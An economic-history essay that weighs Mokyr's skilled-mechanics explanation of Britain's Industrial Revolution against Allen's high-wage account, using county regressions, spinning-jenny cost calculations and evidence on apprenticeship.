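French engineering was in some respects ahead of British engineering. In about 1750 Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a slide rest, a carriage that holds the cutting tool steady and guides it along the work. Henry Maudslay in England and David Wilkinson in America did the same about forty years later. A Frenchman named Senot built a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Maudslay built his in 1797. French engineers did not develop either machine further.

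The best theory was French too. Jean-Charles Borda published a fundamental study of water mills in 1767, and Gaspard de Prony's textbook of 1790 had a better chapter on steam engines than anything available in English. French engineers studied mathematical textbooks in schools, while British engineers learned as apprentices. Kelly and colleagues argue that apprenticeship worked better at the time, because engineers could not make full use of formal theory until after 1850.

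The neglected lathes fit either explanation. France may have lacked the mechanics to exploit them, or it may have had too few buyers of machinery to make machine tools worth developing. Steel provides a clearer test because France had demand for it. French manufacturers imported good files from Britain, and their government worried about depending on a rival. Expensive fuel could have raised the price of French steel, but it doesn't explain why the quality stayed inconsistent despite government support.

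Businesses in Britain were also the first to apply some French inventions. Meisenzahl and Mokyr list continuous papermaking, gas lighting and canned food among the continental examples. British workmen, in turn, took jobs in continental mills and foundries, although it was illegal for them to emigrate until 1824. But moving to Britain did not guarantee success. The Swiss inventor Aimé Argand failed to make money from his oil lamp in Paris and failed again in Britain, even with Boulton's help.

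Most of the evidence that British mechanics were better is anecdotal. In *Britain's Atlantic slave economy, the market for knowledge and skills*, Zahedieh accepts that English metalworkers had an international reputation by 1700, but warns that there is too little data to test their advantage rigorously. Training in Britain also varied widely between places and trades.

### The 2025 prize

In October 2025 Mokyr won half of the Nobel prize in economics "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for a mathematical theory of how new products displace old ones. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025), credits Mokyr with two main ideas but does not mention mechanics. The ideas are that, for one invention to keep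 leading to another, people must understand why things work and society must be open to change.

They do appear in the Nobel committee's longer popular account, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). According to this account, Mokyr argues that sustained growth began in Britain because many artisans and engineers there could understand designs and turn them into commercial products. The account's main theme, however, is the exchange between knowing why something works and knowing how to do it, which the committee suggests AI could strengthen.

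The prize is therefore mostly for explaining why growth continued, and it doesn't settle the argument with Allen about why industrialization started in Britain. *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, calls the winners fully deserving but says the committee overstated how much they had explained.

Alessandro Nuvolari's review of Mokyr's career, *Innovation as economic history* (2026), notes that Mokyr's recent work with Kelly and Ó Gráda puts increasing weight on mechanical skill. Like Crafts, Nuvolari thinks Mokyr's account and Allen's may be complementary. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether skilled mechanics or favourable prices were harder to find outside Britain.

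## What do the statistical tests show?

Watt's trouble with his cylinders shows that one machine depended on skilled metalworkers, but it doesn't show how much skill mattered to industrialization as a whole, compared with wages, coal or access to markets. Economists try to measure this with regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor when the others stay the same. Kelly and colleagues wrote in their 2023 county study that nobody had yet tested the rival explanations of the Industrial Revolution this way.

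### Where textile work grew

Their theory starts with transport. Road freight charges fell by about 40 per cent between 1750 and 1820, and England had added 2,600 miles of canals by 1830. Counties with poor soil could now buy food from elsewhere and specialise in manufacturing. Much of this work, such as making nails or cheap cloth, taught people little they could use on a machine. But some poor counties made watches, tools or cast iron, and their craftsmen could switch to building textile machinery. Kelly and colleagues therefore expected the textile industry to grow where farm wages had been low and mechanics plentiful.

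They tested this on the same 41 English counties they used for metalworking, with data on the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831 and 1851 and the wages of farm labourers in the 1760s. They had no reliable eighteenth-century count of mechanics, so they again relied on the elderly mechanics and toolmakers in the 1851 census. The number of these men living in a county was usually close to the number born there, so few of them seem to have moved.

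The table gives the elasticities from the 2020 version of the study, with standard errors in brackets. The coal and water figures come from regressions that add each to the other factors.

| | Men in textiles, 1831 | Men in textiles, 1851 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics and toolmakers, 1790s | 2.03 (0.47) | 1.66 (0.38) |
| Farm wage, 1760s | −6.11 (1.86) | −4.54 (1.46) |
| Access to markets, 1750 | 0.77 (0.29) | 0.52 (0.23) |
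| Distance to coal | 0.25 (0.57) | 0.02 (0.44) |
| Water power | 0.18 (0.27) | −0.06 (0.22) |
| Share of variation explained, without coal or water | 70% | 66% |

Among otherwise similar counties, the share of men working in textiles in 1831 was about 21 per cent higher in those with 10 per cent more mechanics per head, and about 44 per cent lower in those with 10 per cent higher farm wages. Literacy, banks, lawyers and booksellers added little to the prediction.

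The published article reaches the same conclusion. According to *The Last Crusade*, an online essay about it, the main factors explain about 70 per cent of the variation in 1831, as before, and over 80 per cent in 1851.

Gloucestershire, part of the West Country cloth region that failed to mechanise, shows the pattern. It dominated the English woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century, but by 1851 the factories of West Yorkshire had taken its place. Relative wages also reversed. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, money wages rose by 80 to 90 per cent in the industrial counties but by only 15 to 25 per cent in the agricultural ones, so the north went from being poorly paid to well paid.

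As a check, Kelly and colleagues ran similar regressions for food processing, clothing, shoemaking and woodworking, where techniques had changed little. The skill elasticities were between 0.03 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Mechanics were therefore not just a sign of manufacturing in general. But skill didn't predict employment in the metal industries either, so the evidence that it attracted industry comes from textiles.

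### Which came first, the mechanics or the mills?

Arkwright's patent was already more than 25 years old by the late 1790s, when most of these mechanics were starting their training, so the mills might have created the demand for mechanics rather than arising because mechanics were available. In *Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution* (2017), Ben Zeev, Mokyr and van der Beek argue that the number of apprentices responded readily to demand. They see this as a strength of British training, but it also makes it more likely that new mills quickly led to more mechanics being trained nearby.

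The job titles add to the problem because the census recorded these men's jobs in 1851, not their training. Kelly and colleagues also counted watchmakers, gunsmiths and locksmiths, and found these trades explained little. They reply that many craftsmen trained under millwrights or makers of watch tools and later turned to building machines. That is plausible, but it means a man could appear in the data as a mechanic because his county had filled with mills during his working life.

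To deal with this, Kelly and colleagues use an instrumental variable, something that affects the number of mechanics but is otherwise unconnected to textile employment. They chose the fee masters charged to take on an apprentice watchmaker between 1750 and 1780. Fees should have been low where many skilled metalworkers were competing for apprentices. Similar trades charged similar fees, so a low fee for watchmaking suggests that a county also had plenty of toolmakers and locksmiths.

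The method first predicts the number of mechanics in each county from the county's fee. A 10 per cent higher fee is associated with about 6.5 per cent fewer mechanics. It then uses the predicted numbers in place of the actual ones in the textile regression. For 1831, the skill elasticity rises from 2.1 to 3.2 and the wage elasticity moves from −7.0 to −5.2.

*The Last Crusade* objects that the fee depends on how many masters a county had, and that trade or early textile growth could have increased the numbers of both masters and mechanics. The fee data also run to 1780, by which time Arkwright's machines were in use.

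The essay also points out that correcting the estimate unexpectedly raised it by half. If mills had been attracting mechanics, the original estimate would have exaggerated the effect of skill, and the correction should have lowered it. One innocent explanation is that a count of elderly men is a rough measure of skill sixty years earlier, and errors of that kind push an estimate towards zero. The increase could also be due to chance, because the new estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.15.

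The fee is a fairly weak predictor of the number of mechanics. In the simplest version of the first step, the F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is about 7, and economists generally want at least 10. The fees also come from the records of the London Watchmakers' Company. Kelly and colleagues did not use these records to count watchmakers, because about half of English watchmakers never served an apprenticeship through the company. In Lancashire, the main cotton county, the share was about 80 per cent, so the county's fee reflects only a minority of its apprentices.

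Kelly and colleagues add distance to coal as a second instrument, which strengthens the prediction and gives a skill elasticity of 2.5. They have to assume that coal affected textiles only by increasing the number of mechanics. *Human Capital Formation during the First Industrial Revolution* (De Pleijt, Nuvolari and Weisdorf, 2016) used coal to argue that causation ran from machines to skill instead.

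De Pleijt and colleagues compared the number of steam engines installed in each county by 1800 with the occupations of 2.6 million men in baptism registers from 1813 to 1820. Lancashire had 265 of England's 2,207 engines, while Dorset and Sussex had none. Skilled counties might have bought more engines, so they used the presence of coal-bearing rock as an instrument for the number of engines. An increase of one standard deviation in engines, roughly the typical gap between a county and the average, raised the share of highly skilled mechanical workers by 0.91 standard deviations and lowered the share of unskilled workers by 0.78.

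The two studies make assumptions about coal that can't both be right. If access to coal had helped produce skilled metalworkers for centuries, as Kelly and colleagues argue, then coal-bearing rock increased skill even where nobody installed an engine, and de Pleijt and colleagues overstate the engines' effect on skill. If engines created most of the mechanics near coalfields, then distance to coal partly measures new industry, and Kelly and colleagues can't use it to show that skill came first. Both processes probably took place, since mechanics built the engines and the engines then created work for more mechanics, but we can't determine from these data which process was more important.

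### Skill before the machines

Evidence from before the 1760s avoids part of this problem, because there were no cotton mills yet to attract anyone. *The Wheels of Change* (Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek, 2022) traces the supply of millwrights in the first half of the eighteenth century back to medieval watermills. In an earlier version of the paper, van der Beek and colleagues conclude that, in places that had adopted watermills in the Middle Ages, the mills and the millwrights together determined where industry was located from the late thirteenth century to the eve of the Industrial Revolution.

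This is better evidence than the 1851 census that mechanical skill was concentrated in certain places before the new machines arrived. It also fits the early cotton industry, which ran mainly on water. But places with good streams had both the mills and the people who maintained them, so it is hard to isolate the effect of skill from that of water power. Because the study ends just before the Industrial Revolution, it can't show that those places mechanised because of their wrights.

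*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick 2026) tests Mokyr's broader claim that theory and practice began to contribute to each other in the eighteenth century. Koschnick used about 300,000 English book titles and short patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles in this period averaged 55 words and served as summaries. A language model trained on historical text was used to estimate how innovative each work was and how much it drew on other fields.

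In the early seventeenth century, works that drew on the other kind of knowledge were no more innovative than others in their field, and sometimes less so. Around 1740, they became more innovative than the others. Poetry, drama and other unrelated subjects did not show the same change, so a general shift in writing style is a less likely explanation.

Some of Koschnick's findings bear on skill. Fellows of the Royal Society, members of the Society of Arts and authors with a university education drew more on other fields. Theory also contributed more to practical works concerned with precise measurement, which suggests a link with instrument making. But the study includes only people who published or took out patents, so it misses a millwright who learned his trade by practice and wrote nothing down. It therefore supports Mokyr's case for knowledge much more than his case for mechanics. The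 study also covers only England, and Koschnick regards factor-price explanations as complementary.

### How much can 41 counties show?

The estimates are imprecise because there are so few counties. For 1831, the skill elasticity could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 3.0, and the wage elasticity from about −2.3 to −9.9. Both ranges exclude zero, so the direction of each relationship is more certain than its size.

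The skill measure is also based on a small number of mechanics. In a lecture on this research, *The Industrial Revolution and the Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2023) reports that the 1851 census recorded 2,680 mechanics and 1,539 toolmakers among more than 700,000 men over 60 in England and Wales. Even if all of them had been English, they would have averaged only about 100 per county. In the smaller counties, a few men could noticeably change the figure.

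A mistake in one wage can matter as much. Kelly and colleagues took their wage figures from a historian who gave the Nottinghamshire wage as 9 shillings, but Arthur Young had recorded 6. With an elasticity of about −6, a 50% higher wage cuts the predicted share of textile workers to about a twelfth. Kelly and colleagues corrected this error, but they did not have a second source like Young's for every county.

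They also in effect left one county out of each regression by treating it as a special case. In the main regression for 1831, that county was Shropshire. De Pleijt and colleagues name Shropshire, along with Lancashire and West Yorkshire, as a county with a high share of skilled mechanical workers, but it was known for iron rather than cloth. Leaving it out probably makes the link between mechanics and textiles look closer than it was. The omission is defensible because Shropshire's mechanics had other work, but that is also a reason to doubt that mechanics alone determined where the textile industry grew.

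The factors that seemed to matter have changed between versions of the research. *Roots of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2015) compared 42 counties and already found that industry had grown only in low-wage areas. It attributed this mainly to small farms, which were associated with better nutrition and taller people, and to dense population relative to farmland. By 2020 mechanics were the main explanation, and population density had almost no effect of its own on textile employment.

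The earlier explanation may still be partly right, because well-fed, crowded districts could have produced more mechanics. In the 2020 version, population density in 1700 helps predict the number of mechanics. But because there are only about 40 counties and several of their features are correlated, more than one explanation can fit the data well.

In Mokyr's lecture, water power and the number of mechanics and toolmakers explain over 85 per cent of the variation in industrial employment, and access to markets adds little. In the textile regressions, access to markets matters and water power doesn't. The difference could be real, because the lecture covers all industry and not just textiles. The lecture's use of farm wages as an instrument for skill is more troubling. It assumes that wages affected industry only by changing the number of mechanics, but in the textile regressions wages have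 a large effect even among counties with the same number of mechanics.

### Low wages in a high-wage country

Kelly and colleagues write that the wage elasticity of about −6 "helps put to rest" theories that trace the Industrial Revolution to high wages. This goes too far, partly because the wages they use are those of male farm labourers, whereas the first spinning machines mostly replaced women.

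Farm wages also depended on the quality of the land. Kelly and colleagues report that a county's wages had a correlation of 0.5 with its suitability for growing wheat and 0.6 with its land tax per acre. Low wages were partly a sign that farming offered a poor living, so low-wage counties had many people looking for other work, regardless of what machines cost.

The larger difficulty is that Allen compares countries, while this evidence compares English counties. A manufacturer choosing between two counties would have paid a similar price for a machine in either, so it made sense to build his mill where labour was cheaper. That doesn't tell us whether the mill would have been profitable in France, where the machine cost more relative to wages. Lancashire wages could have been low by English standards and still higher than French wages relative to the price of a machine. As *The Last Crusade*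 says, testing Allen's theory requires data on wages, energy prices and productivity from several countries.

The county results do cause Allen some difficulty, though. Southern clothmakers paid higher wages than their northern competitors, so a machine that saved the same amount of labour would have saved them more money. By Allen's reasoning, they should have been especially keen to buy machines, yet many did not adopt them. Some may have expected northern mills to undersell them even if they mechanised, but a shortage of people who could build and repair the machines is a good explanation for why so many did not.

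The evidence on skill also comes only from English counties, so a strong link between mechanics and textiles there doesn't show that England had more mechanics than France. Mokyr tries to fill this gap with a calculation. If ability is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, raising the mean by 1 per cent increases the number of people above 140 by about 50 per cent. A country with slightly better-fed or better-trained workers could therefore have had many more exceptional ones.

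The calculation is correct, but its cut-off is far too high for the mechanics Mokyr has in mind. Only about 3 people in 100,000 are more than four standard deviations above the mean, whereas he thinks the important mechanics made up perhaps 2 per cent of the labour force. With a 2 per cent cut-off, the same improvement in the average increases their number by about 27 per cent. That would still be a useful advantage, but the higher British average is an assumption.

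We also can't use the county elasticity to calculate how much textile employment would have grown if the whole country had had more mechanics. Taken literally, an elasticity of 2 means that doubling the number of mechanics quadruples the share of men working in textiles. That might describe the difference between two counties, because one could take customers from the other, as West Yorkshire did from Gloucestershire. If every county had doubled its mechanics at once, they would all have been competing for the same customers, and total textile employment would have grown by much less.

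### When labour suddenly became scarce

A fairer test of Allen's mechanism would look at places where labour became scarce for reasons unrelated to the soil or to machines. Voth, Caprettini and Trew ran such a test in *Fighting for Growth*, using war as the source of scarcity. They found that farmers adopted more threshing machines where the British armed forces had recruited more men.

This is compatible with the finding that textiles grew in low-wage counties. A county with permanently high farm wages usually had good land, which gave its people less reason to take up manufacturing. When the navy took men away, the land stayed the same but labour became scarcer, so farmers had a stronger reason to buy a machine. A sudden labour shortage can therefore encourage mechanisation even if industry generally does better where wages have long been low.

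The study examines the adoption of threshing machines, which had already been invented, and so covers farming rather than textiles. It supports Allen's claim that expensive labour made people more willing to buy machines. It doesn't show that expensive labour led anyone to invent the spinning jenny, or that wages explain the difference between Britain and France.

### Wages and labour saving from 1700 to 1914

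Another test follows Britain as a whole over two centuries. Otojanov, Fouquet and Granville (2023), in *Factor prices and induced technical change in the industrial revolution*, conclude that the adoption of labour-saving technology was largely a response to changes in relative factor prices. An earlier working paper with the same title, by Otojanov and Fouquet, describes one way of measuring this. It treats national output as the result of labour, capital and energy:

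Y = [(1 − γ) × ((A × L)^α × K^(1 − α))^φ + γ × (B × E)^φ]^(1/φ)

Y is output, and L, K and E are the amounts of labour, capital and energy. A is the effectiveness of labour and B is the effectiveness of energy. α is labour's weight relative to capital, which Otojanov and Fouquet set at 0.6, and γ is a scaling factor of 0.2.

φ depends on how easily producers could replace labour and capital with energy, or the reverse. Otojanov and Fouquet estimate that this was difficult. When energy became 1 per cent cheaper relative to the combination of labour and capital, producers used only about 0.185 per cent more of it relative to that combination. With this estimate, they could calculate A for each year from output, the amounts of labour and capital, and labour's share of costs. They treat a rise in A as labour-saving progress and compare it with real wages.

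| | 1700–1770 | 1770–1840 | 1840–1914 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of labour-saving index, % a year | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Growth of real wages, % a year | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The correlation is very strong after 1840, but it doesn't show that high wages caused the labour saving. Better techniques increase what each worker produces, so employers can afford to pay more. Two series that both rise steadily for seventy years will also be highly correlated even if neither affects the other.

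The working paper's index also can't distinguish technology that saved labour from technology that saved capital, which is the distinction Allen's argument depends on. In its formula, doubling the effectiveness of labour has the same effect on output as multiplying the effectiveness of capital by about 2.8. The published article also considers improvements in the effectiveness of capital, so this objection may not apply to it.

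Otojanov and Fouquet also estimate an average yearly trend of 0.7 per cent in the labour index and −0.7 per cent in the energy index, and they take the difference as support for Allen. But the standard errors are 3.0 and 3.4 percentage points, so neither trend is distinguishable from zero.

The timing also fits Allen's argument poorly. The correlation between wages and labour saving was only 0.20 between 1700 and 1770, the period in which Hargreaves built the jenny and Arkwright patented the water frame. Otojanov and Fouquet's own figures show no significant rise in wages relative to the cost of capital and coal before 1830. Allen can answer that British wages were already high relative to those costs and didn't need to rise further. Testing this would require similar figures for France.

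## Would more mechanics, or different prices, have changed the outcome?

The county regressions treat wages and mechanical skill as separate influences, but anyone thinking of developing a machine in the 1760s had to consider both at once. A machine could save each buyer a lot of money and still be a bad project if few people bought it, or if it took a fortune to get it working. This can be written as a condition. A machine is worth developing if

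N × G > D

N is the number of buyers, and D is the development cost, including failed prototypes. G is each buyer's net gain, the present value of the machine's lifetime savings minus its maintenance and price.

High wages raise G, because each hour of work saved is worth more. Skilled mechanics lower D, because they make fewer false starts. They also raise G if they can build the machine more cheaply or keep it in better repair.

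Crafts points out that most of this condition is already in Allen's book. Pseudoerasmus credits Crafts with a simple way to reconcile Allen with Mokyr, in which Allen explains the demand for inventions and Mokyr explains the supply. The division isn't perfect, because skill also affects the price of the machine and therefore the demand for it.

### What it took to repay £500

Allen thinks the spinning jenny cannot have cost more than £500 to develop. Hargreaves spent about three years on it, and a hand-loom weaver like him earned at most £50 a year. He also bought materials and may have paid for some help. Robert Peel, a farmer who also supplied cotton to home workers, supported him while he worked.

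Allen's central figures for the jenny let us calculate how many sales would have justified this £500 cost, though he did not do so himself. An English spinner saved 333 pence a year after maintenance. At 15 per cent interest, a penny a year for ten years was worth about 5.02 pence at the time of purchase, so her savings were worth about 1,670 pence. The jenny cost 840 pence, which left her a gain of about 830 pence, or £3.46. About 145 sales would therefore have covered the £500.

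Even if the jenny had cost £5,000 to develop, about 1,450 sales would have been enough to justify the expense. Britain had somewhere between 8,000 and 20,000 jennies in the 1780s, so the jenny would still have been worth developing if a shortage of mechanics in Lancashire had made development many times more expensive.

But most of the gain went to the spinners. Hargreaves patented the jenny, but when he tried to enforce the patent in 1770, his attorney told him he would lose because he had already sold jennies in Lancashire. If 8,000 spinners each gained £3.46, he could have recovered £500 by collecting only about 1.8 per cent of their total gain, but he had no reliable way to collect it without a valid patent.

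The case for developing the jenny is much weaker at the lower wages that Humphries and Schneider found in spinners' records. If a full day's spinning was worth 4d instead of 6.25d, the gain falls from 830 pence to about 77, and the number of sales needed rises to about 1,560. With 8,000 jennies in use, the inventor would have had to collect almost a fifth of the spinners' total gain. At that wage, a spinner would still have gained slightly from buying a jenny, but an investor would have had little reason to pay for developing one. Allen's wage figures therefore matter even more for his account of invention than for his account of adoption.

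Roller spinning was far more expensive to develop than the jenny. Jedediah Strutt, one of Arkwright's backers, said in 1774 that the project had cost £13,000. Wyatt and Paul reportedly spent £50,000 to £60,000 on their machine in the 1740s. If each buyer had gained only as much as a buyer of a jenny, Arkwright would have needed about 3,800 customers to recover this cost, and Wyatt and Paul between 14,000 and 17,000. Arkwright needed far fewer because he licensed his frame only in units of a thousand spindles and each mill owner had much more to gain.

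Skilled help was worth a lot on projects of this size. If better mechanics had cut Arkwright's costs by a tenth, they would have saved £1,300, more than twice the whole cost of the jenny. Better mechanics might explain why his costs differed from Wyatt and Paul's, but he may also have learned from their attempt, and both totals are unaudited claims from the time. Arkwright also had a larger market than they did, since Britain imported about 3 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the 1750s and 18 million in 1786.

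### Could better mechanics have made the jenny pay in France?

On Allen's central figures, a jenny would have saved a French spinner 320 sous a year after maintenance. At 15 per cent interest, ten years of these savings were worth about 1,606 sous, but the jenny cost 2,800. Buying one would have left her about 1,194 sous worse off than investing the money elsewhere at that rate. More customers would have increased the total loss, so the jenny would not have been worth inventing in France even if development had cost nothing.

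Better mechanics could still have helped by making the jenny cheaper. Allen sets maintenance at a tenth of the purchase price, so a cheaper jenny would also have cost less to maintain. It would have broken even in France at a price of about 2,005 sous, 28 per cent below the French price Allen uses.

That is a large reduction to expect from skill alone. Allen's general index of capital prices gives labour and materials equal weight. If labour also accounted for half the price of a French jenny, mechanics would have had to cut the cost of their work by 57 per cent, which is hard to imagine for a machine that a local carpenter could build. But Allen's French price may be too high, in which case a much smaller saving, or none, would have been enough.

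The result also depends on what a spinner did with the time the jenny saved. Allen assumes she spun the same amount of yarn in fewer hours, while Gragnolati and colleagues assume she spun for the same number of hours and produced more. A compromise is to assume that her total working time, including preparation and reeling, stayed the same. The table applies the condition to each case, using 15 per cent interest, ten years of use and Arthur Young's exchange rate of two sous to the penny.

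| What stays the same after buying a jenny | Gain per jenny, England | English sales needed to cover £500 | Gain per jenny, France | French sales needed to cover £500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of yarn | 830 pence | 145 | −1,194 sous | No number is enough |
| Total working time | 1,825 pence | 66 | 240 sous | about 1,000 |
| Hours spent spinning | 5,012 pence | 24 | 4,830 sous | 50 |

In the top row, even the best mechanics in Europe could not have given a French inventor a machine worth buying unless they also made it much cheaper. In the bottom row, 50 customers would have been enough to cover the cost of development, so prices do not explain why nobody in France invented the jenny. But if a lack of skilled help had raised that cost to £10,000, a French inventor would have needed about 1,000 customers.

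The middle row is the most realistic, because the jenny sped up spinning but not the preparation of the cotton. It is also where a small improvement in skill would have mattered most. France had about 900 jennies in 1790, slightly fewer than the 1,000 sales needed. If French mechanics had built them for 10 per cent less, the gain per jenny would have risen from 240 to about 660 sous, and about 360 sales would have been enough.

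But this result depends heavily on Allen's estimate of how long preparation took. With John Holker's lower estimate, the French gain rises to about 1,820 sous, and only about 130 sales are needed. So we can't say whether extra skill would have changed anything in France without knowing how spinners divided their time, and historians have very little evidence about that.

France did import some skilled workers. *Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution* recounts that Holker relied on 20 English artisans and mechanics when he set up a textile factory in Normandy for the French government in 1752. He placed them among the French workers so their skills would spread. French workmen were later able to copy the jenny, which fits Allen's view that building it was not the main difficulty. But twenty people could not have transformed the skills of a whole country, so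 we can learn little from their experience about more complicated machines.

### How many customers were enough?

High wages and profitable machines were not enough to make a country inventive. Crafts estimates that a jenny would have earned a return of 29.5 per cent in Philadelphia. It cost 1,500 pence there, but wages were about 50 per cent higher than in England. At 15 per cent interest, the gain was about 884 pence per jenny, slightly more than in England. Crafts suggests that America may not have been more inventive because its market was too small or it had too few trained people.

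A small market could explain why Americans didn't invent the jenny only if it was very small, since fewer than 140 American sales would have covered the £500 development cost. A shortage of trained people is also a doubtful explanation, because the machine was so simple. Americans may have had no need to invent something they could import. A 24-spindle jenny arrived in America in 1775, about ten years after Hargreaves built his first.

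Gragnolati and colleagues (2014) give market size a larger role, basing their explanation on how much yarn each spinner could sell. They conclude that swapping the two countries' sales per spinner would have reversed their industrial fortunes, while swapping their relative prices would not have changed the outcome.

Their own figures do not support the second half of this claim very well. They estimate that a spinner facing French prices needed to produce about 74 pounds of yarn a year to justify a jenny, and that the average English spinner produced about that much in 1766–67, so she would only just have broken even. For 1764–65, when Hargreaves was inventing the jenny, the same method gives an average of only about 53 pounds. French prices could easily have delayed the jenny in England, even with English sales.

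Gragnolati and colleagues also use market size to explain why the jenny did not come from the Netherlands, then the richest country. Only 33 per cent of Dutch people had incomes above a respectable subsistence level in 1732, compared with 51 per cent of English people in 1759. The Dutch population was also about a sixth of England's.

Population alone can't explain the Dutch case. Even a sixth of England's 8,000 to 20,000 jennies would have been 1,300 to 3,300, many more than the 145 needed to cover £500. The lack of a Dutch cotton industry, which Allen emphasises, is a better explanation. Market size matters much more for expensive projects like roller spinning, and it also mattered for the steam engine. Crafts notes that Allen attributes Belgium's failure to invent the engine to its small coal industry rather than its prices.

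Pseudoerasmus complains that critics of Allen's wage figures often ignore market size. They ask whether the gap between British and French wages was large, when they should ask whether it was large enough given the difference in market size. Even a small gap could be decisive for a machine that was expensive to develop, because the savings would be multiplied across thousands of users. Market size also depended on more than population, since internal trade barriers could divide a large country and colonies could add customers to a small one.

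The condition also doesn't require the customers to live in the inventor's country. If the jenny was worth £3.46 to each English buyer, a French inventor could in principle have developed it for them. Allen's argument explains why someone would invent a machine for British users, but not why that person would be in Britain. Inventors probably worked on problems they saw around them. Hargreaves was a Lancashire weaver who needed yarn, and a mechanic in Rouen would have known much less about what Lancashire weavers wanted. Patents and the difficulty of collecting payment abroad would also have discouraged foreigners.

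### Did British employers run short of mechanics?

If a shortage of skill held industry back in Britain itself, employers should have had trouble finding mechanics, and by the 1790s they did. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained from London that high wages in the cotton trade had "deprived this place of many of the best Clock Makers and Instrument Makers". When Matthew Boulton begged him that year to lend a man for nine days, Rennie refused, saying that "Danish and American pimps" had lured away some of his best workmen and that he was making "foremen of men scarcely fit to be hindmen".

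Kelly and colleagues say that Boulton and Watt suffered some of the worst shortages of skilled mechanics. Other firms kept poaching their millwrights. Boulton and Watt's engines were unreliable, customers waited a long time for them, and the firm offered no after-sales service. More mechanics would therefore probably have helped steam power spread faster in Britain, at least among owners who could afford the coal.

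France seems to have been shorter of mechanics than Britain. According to Kelly and colleagues, highly skilled workers earned considerably less in England than in France. From the mid-eighteenth century, the higher French pay drew a small but steady flow of the best British artisans to France, and the flow increased after 1815. Pay is a better guide to scarcity than employers' complaints of shortages, because a fast-growing industry may run short of workers even where there are many. But emigrants' pay probably exaggerates the difference, because a French employer had to persuade a British mechanic to leave home and, until 1824, to break the law.

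The complaints are also too late to be good evidence about the famous inventions. By 1791 the jenny was nearly thirty years old and cotton mills were competing for clockmakers. In the late 1760s, Arkwright was able to hire one clockmaker and borrow a smith from an instrument maker in the same town. Watt had trouble finding good workmen in those years, but he was in Scotland, and he solved much of the problem by moving to Birmingham.

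Britain could also train more mechanics fairly easily. *Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution* uses tax records from 1710 to 1805 to measure how much apprenticeship fees rose when more families wanted places for their sons. Fees should fall when masters offer more places for other reasons, which would hide how masters respond to demand. The study therefore looks at changes in demand that came from changes in death rates and in the number of young people.

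It finds that a 1 per cent increase in the number of apprentices raised fees by only 0.15 to 0.2 per cent. At that rate, doubling the number would have raised fees by about 11 to 15 per cent. Fees rose for a time after new technology increased demand, but eventually returned to their earlier level. More than 90 per cent of masters appear in the records with only one apprentice, so the growth in apprentices seems to have come mostly from new masters taking one on.

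*Skill Choice and Skill Complementarity in Eighteenth Century England* (2015) similarly finds that new inventions between 1710 and 1772 increased both the number of apprentices and their share of fifteen-year-olds. The increase was greatest in the highly skilled mechanical trades.

These findings give some support to Allen's view that demand created skill. If families and masters responded this readily, a shortage of mechanics could delay a British manufacturer for some years but was unlikely to stop him permanently. The law set apprenticeships at seven years, although many apprentices left earlier. Extra mechanics would have been most valuable during sudden expansions like that of the 1780s and 1790s, when employers could not wait for new apprentices to finish training.

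The same findings can support Mokyr if other countries could not expand training as easily. English guilds had lost most of their power, and a man who had completed his apprenticeship could work anywhere in the country. In most of France, guilds still imposed fairly rigid rules, and apprentices rarely moved far from home. But historians increasingly doubt that French guilds held back new techniques. The estimates of how apprenticeship responded to demand also cover only England, and they count apprentices without measuring how skilled they became, though a country could quickly train large numbers of mediocre mechanics.

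### When scarce workers encourage invention

Mokyr also objects to Allen that prices may influence what kind of machine people invent without making them invent more. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, worked out when scarce labour speeds up invention. A shortage of workers raises wages, so a machine that replaces workers saves more money. But it also leaves fewer workers to use new machines and reduces firms' profits, which makes invention less rewarding.

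Scarce labour encourages invention if the new technology lowers labour's marginal product (the extra output from one more worker), and discourages invention if the technology raises it. Acemoglu calls the first kind of technology "strongly labor saving" and the second "strongly labor complementary".

One of his examples shows how the first case works:

Output = 3 × [θ × K^(1/3) + (1 − θ) × L^(1/3)] × T^(2/3)

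θ measures how far technology has shifted work from people to machines, and raising it costs 1.5 × θ². If capital and land are fixed at 1, the inventor's best choice is θ = 1 − L^(1/3), where L is labour, so fewer workers lead to a higher θ. With 1/64 of a unit of labour, θ is 0.75 and the wage is 4. If a law then sets the wage at 5, employment falls by almost half, to 1/125, and θ rises to 0.80. The higher wage has led to more advanced technology, but total output may still fall because fewer people are working.

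In many standard models of the economy, by contrast, a country with fewer workers has less reason to invent. This happens when better technology multiplies every worker's output by the same amount, because one more worker then adds more to output than before. It is always true in the Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists commonly use to describe output.

Whether scarce labour encouraged invention in eighteenth-century Britain depends partly on how easily employers could replace workers with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Suppose that technology makes each worker more effective, and that doubling both labour and capital doubles output. Technology is then strongly labour saving, and scarce labour encourages invention, if the elasticity is smaller than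 capital's share of income. According to Crafts, Allen's model of the British economy uses an elasticity of 0.2, which is below the weight of 0.4 that Crafts gave capital in his separate growth accounting of 2019. On these figures, scarce labour would have encouraged invention. But the value of 0.2 is an assumption, not a measurement, and any elasticity above 0.4 would reverse the conclusion.

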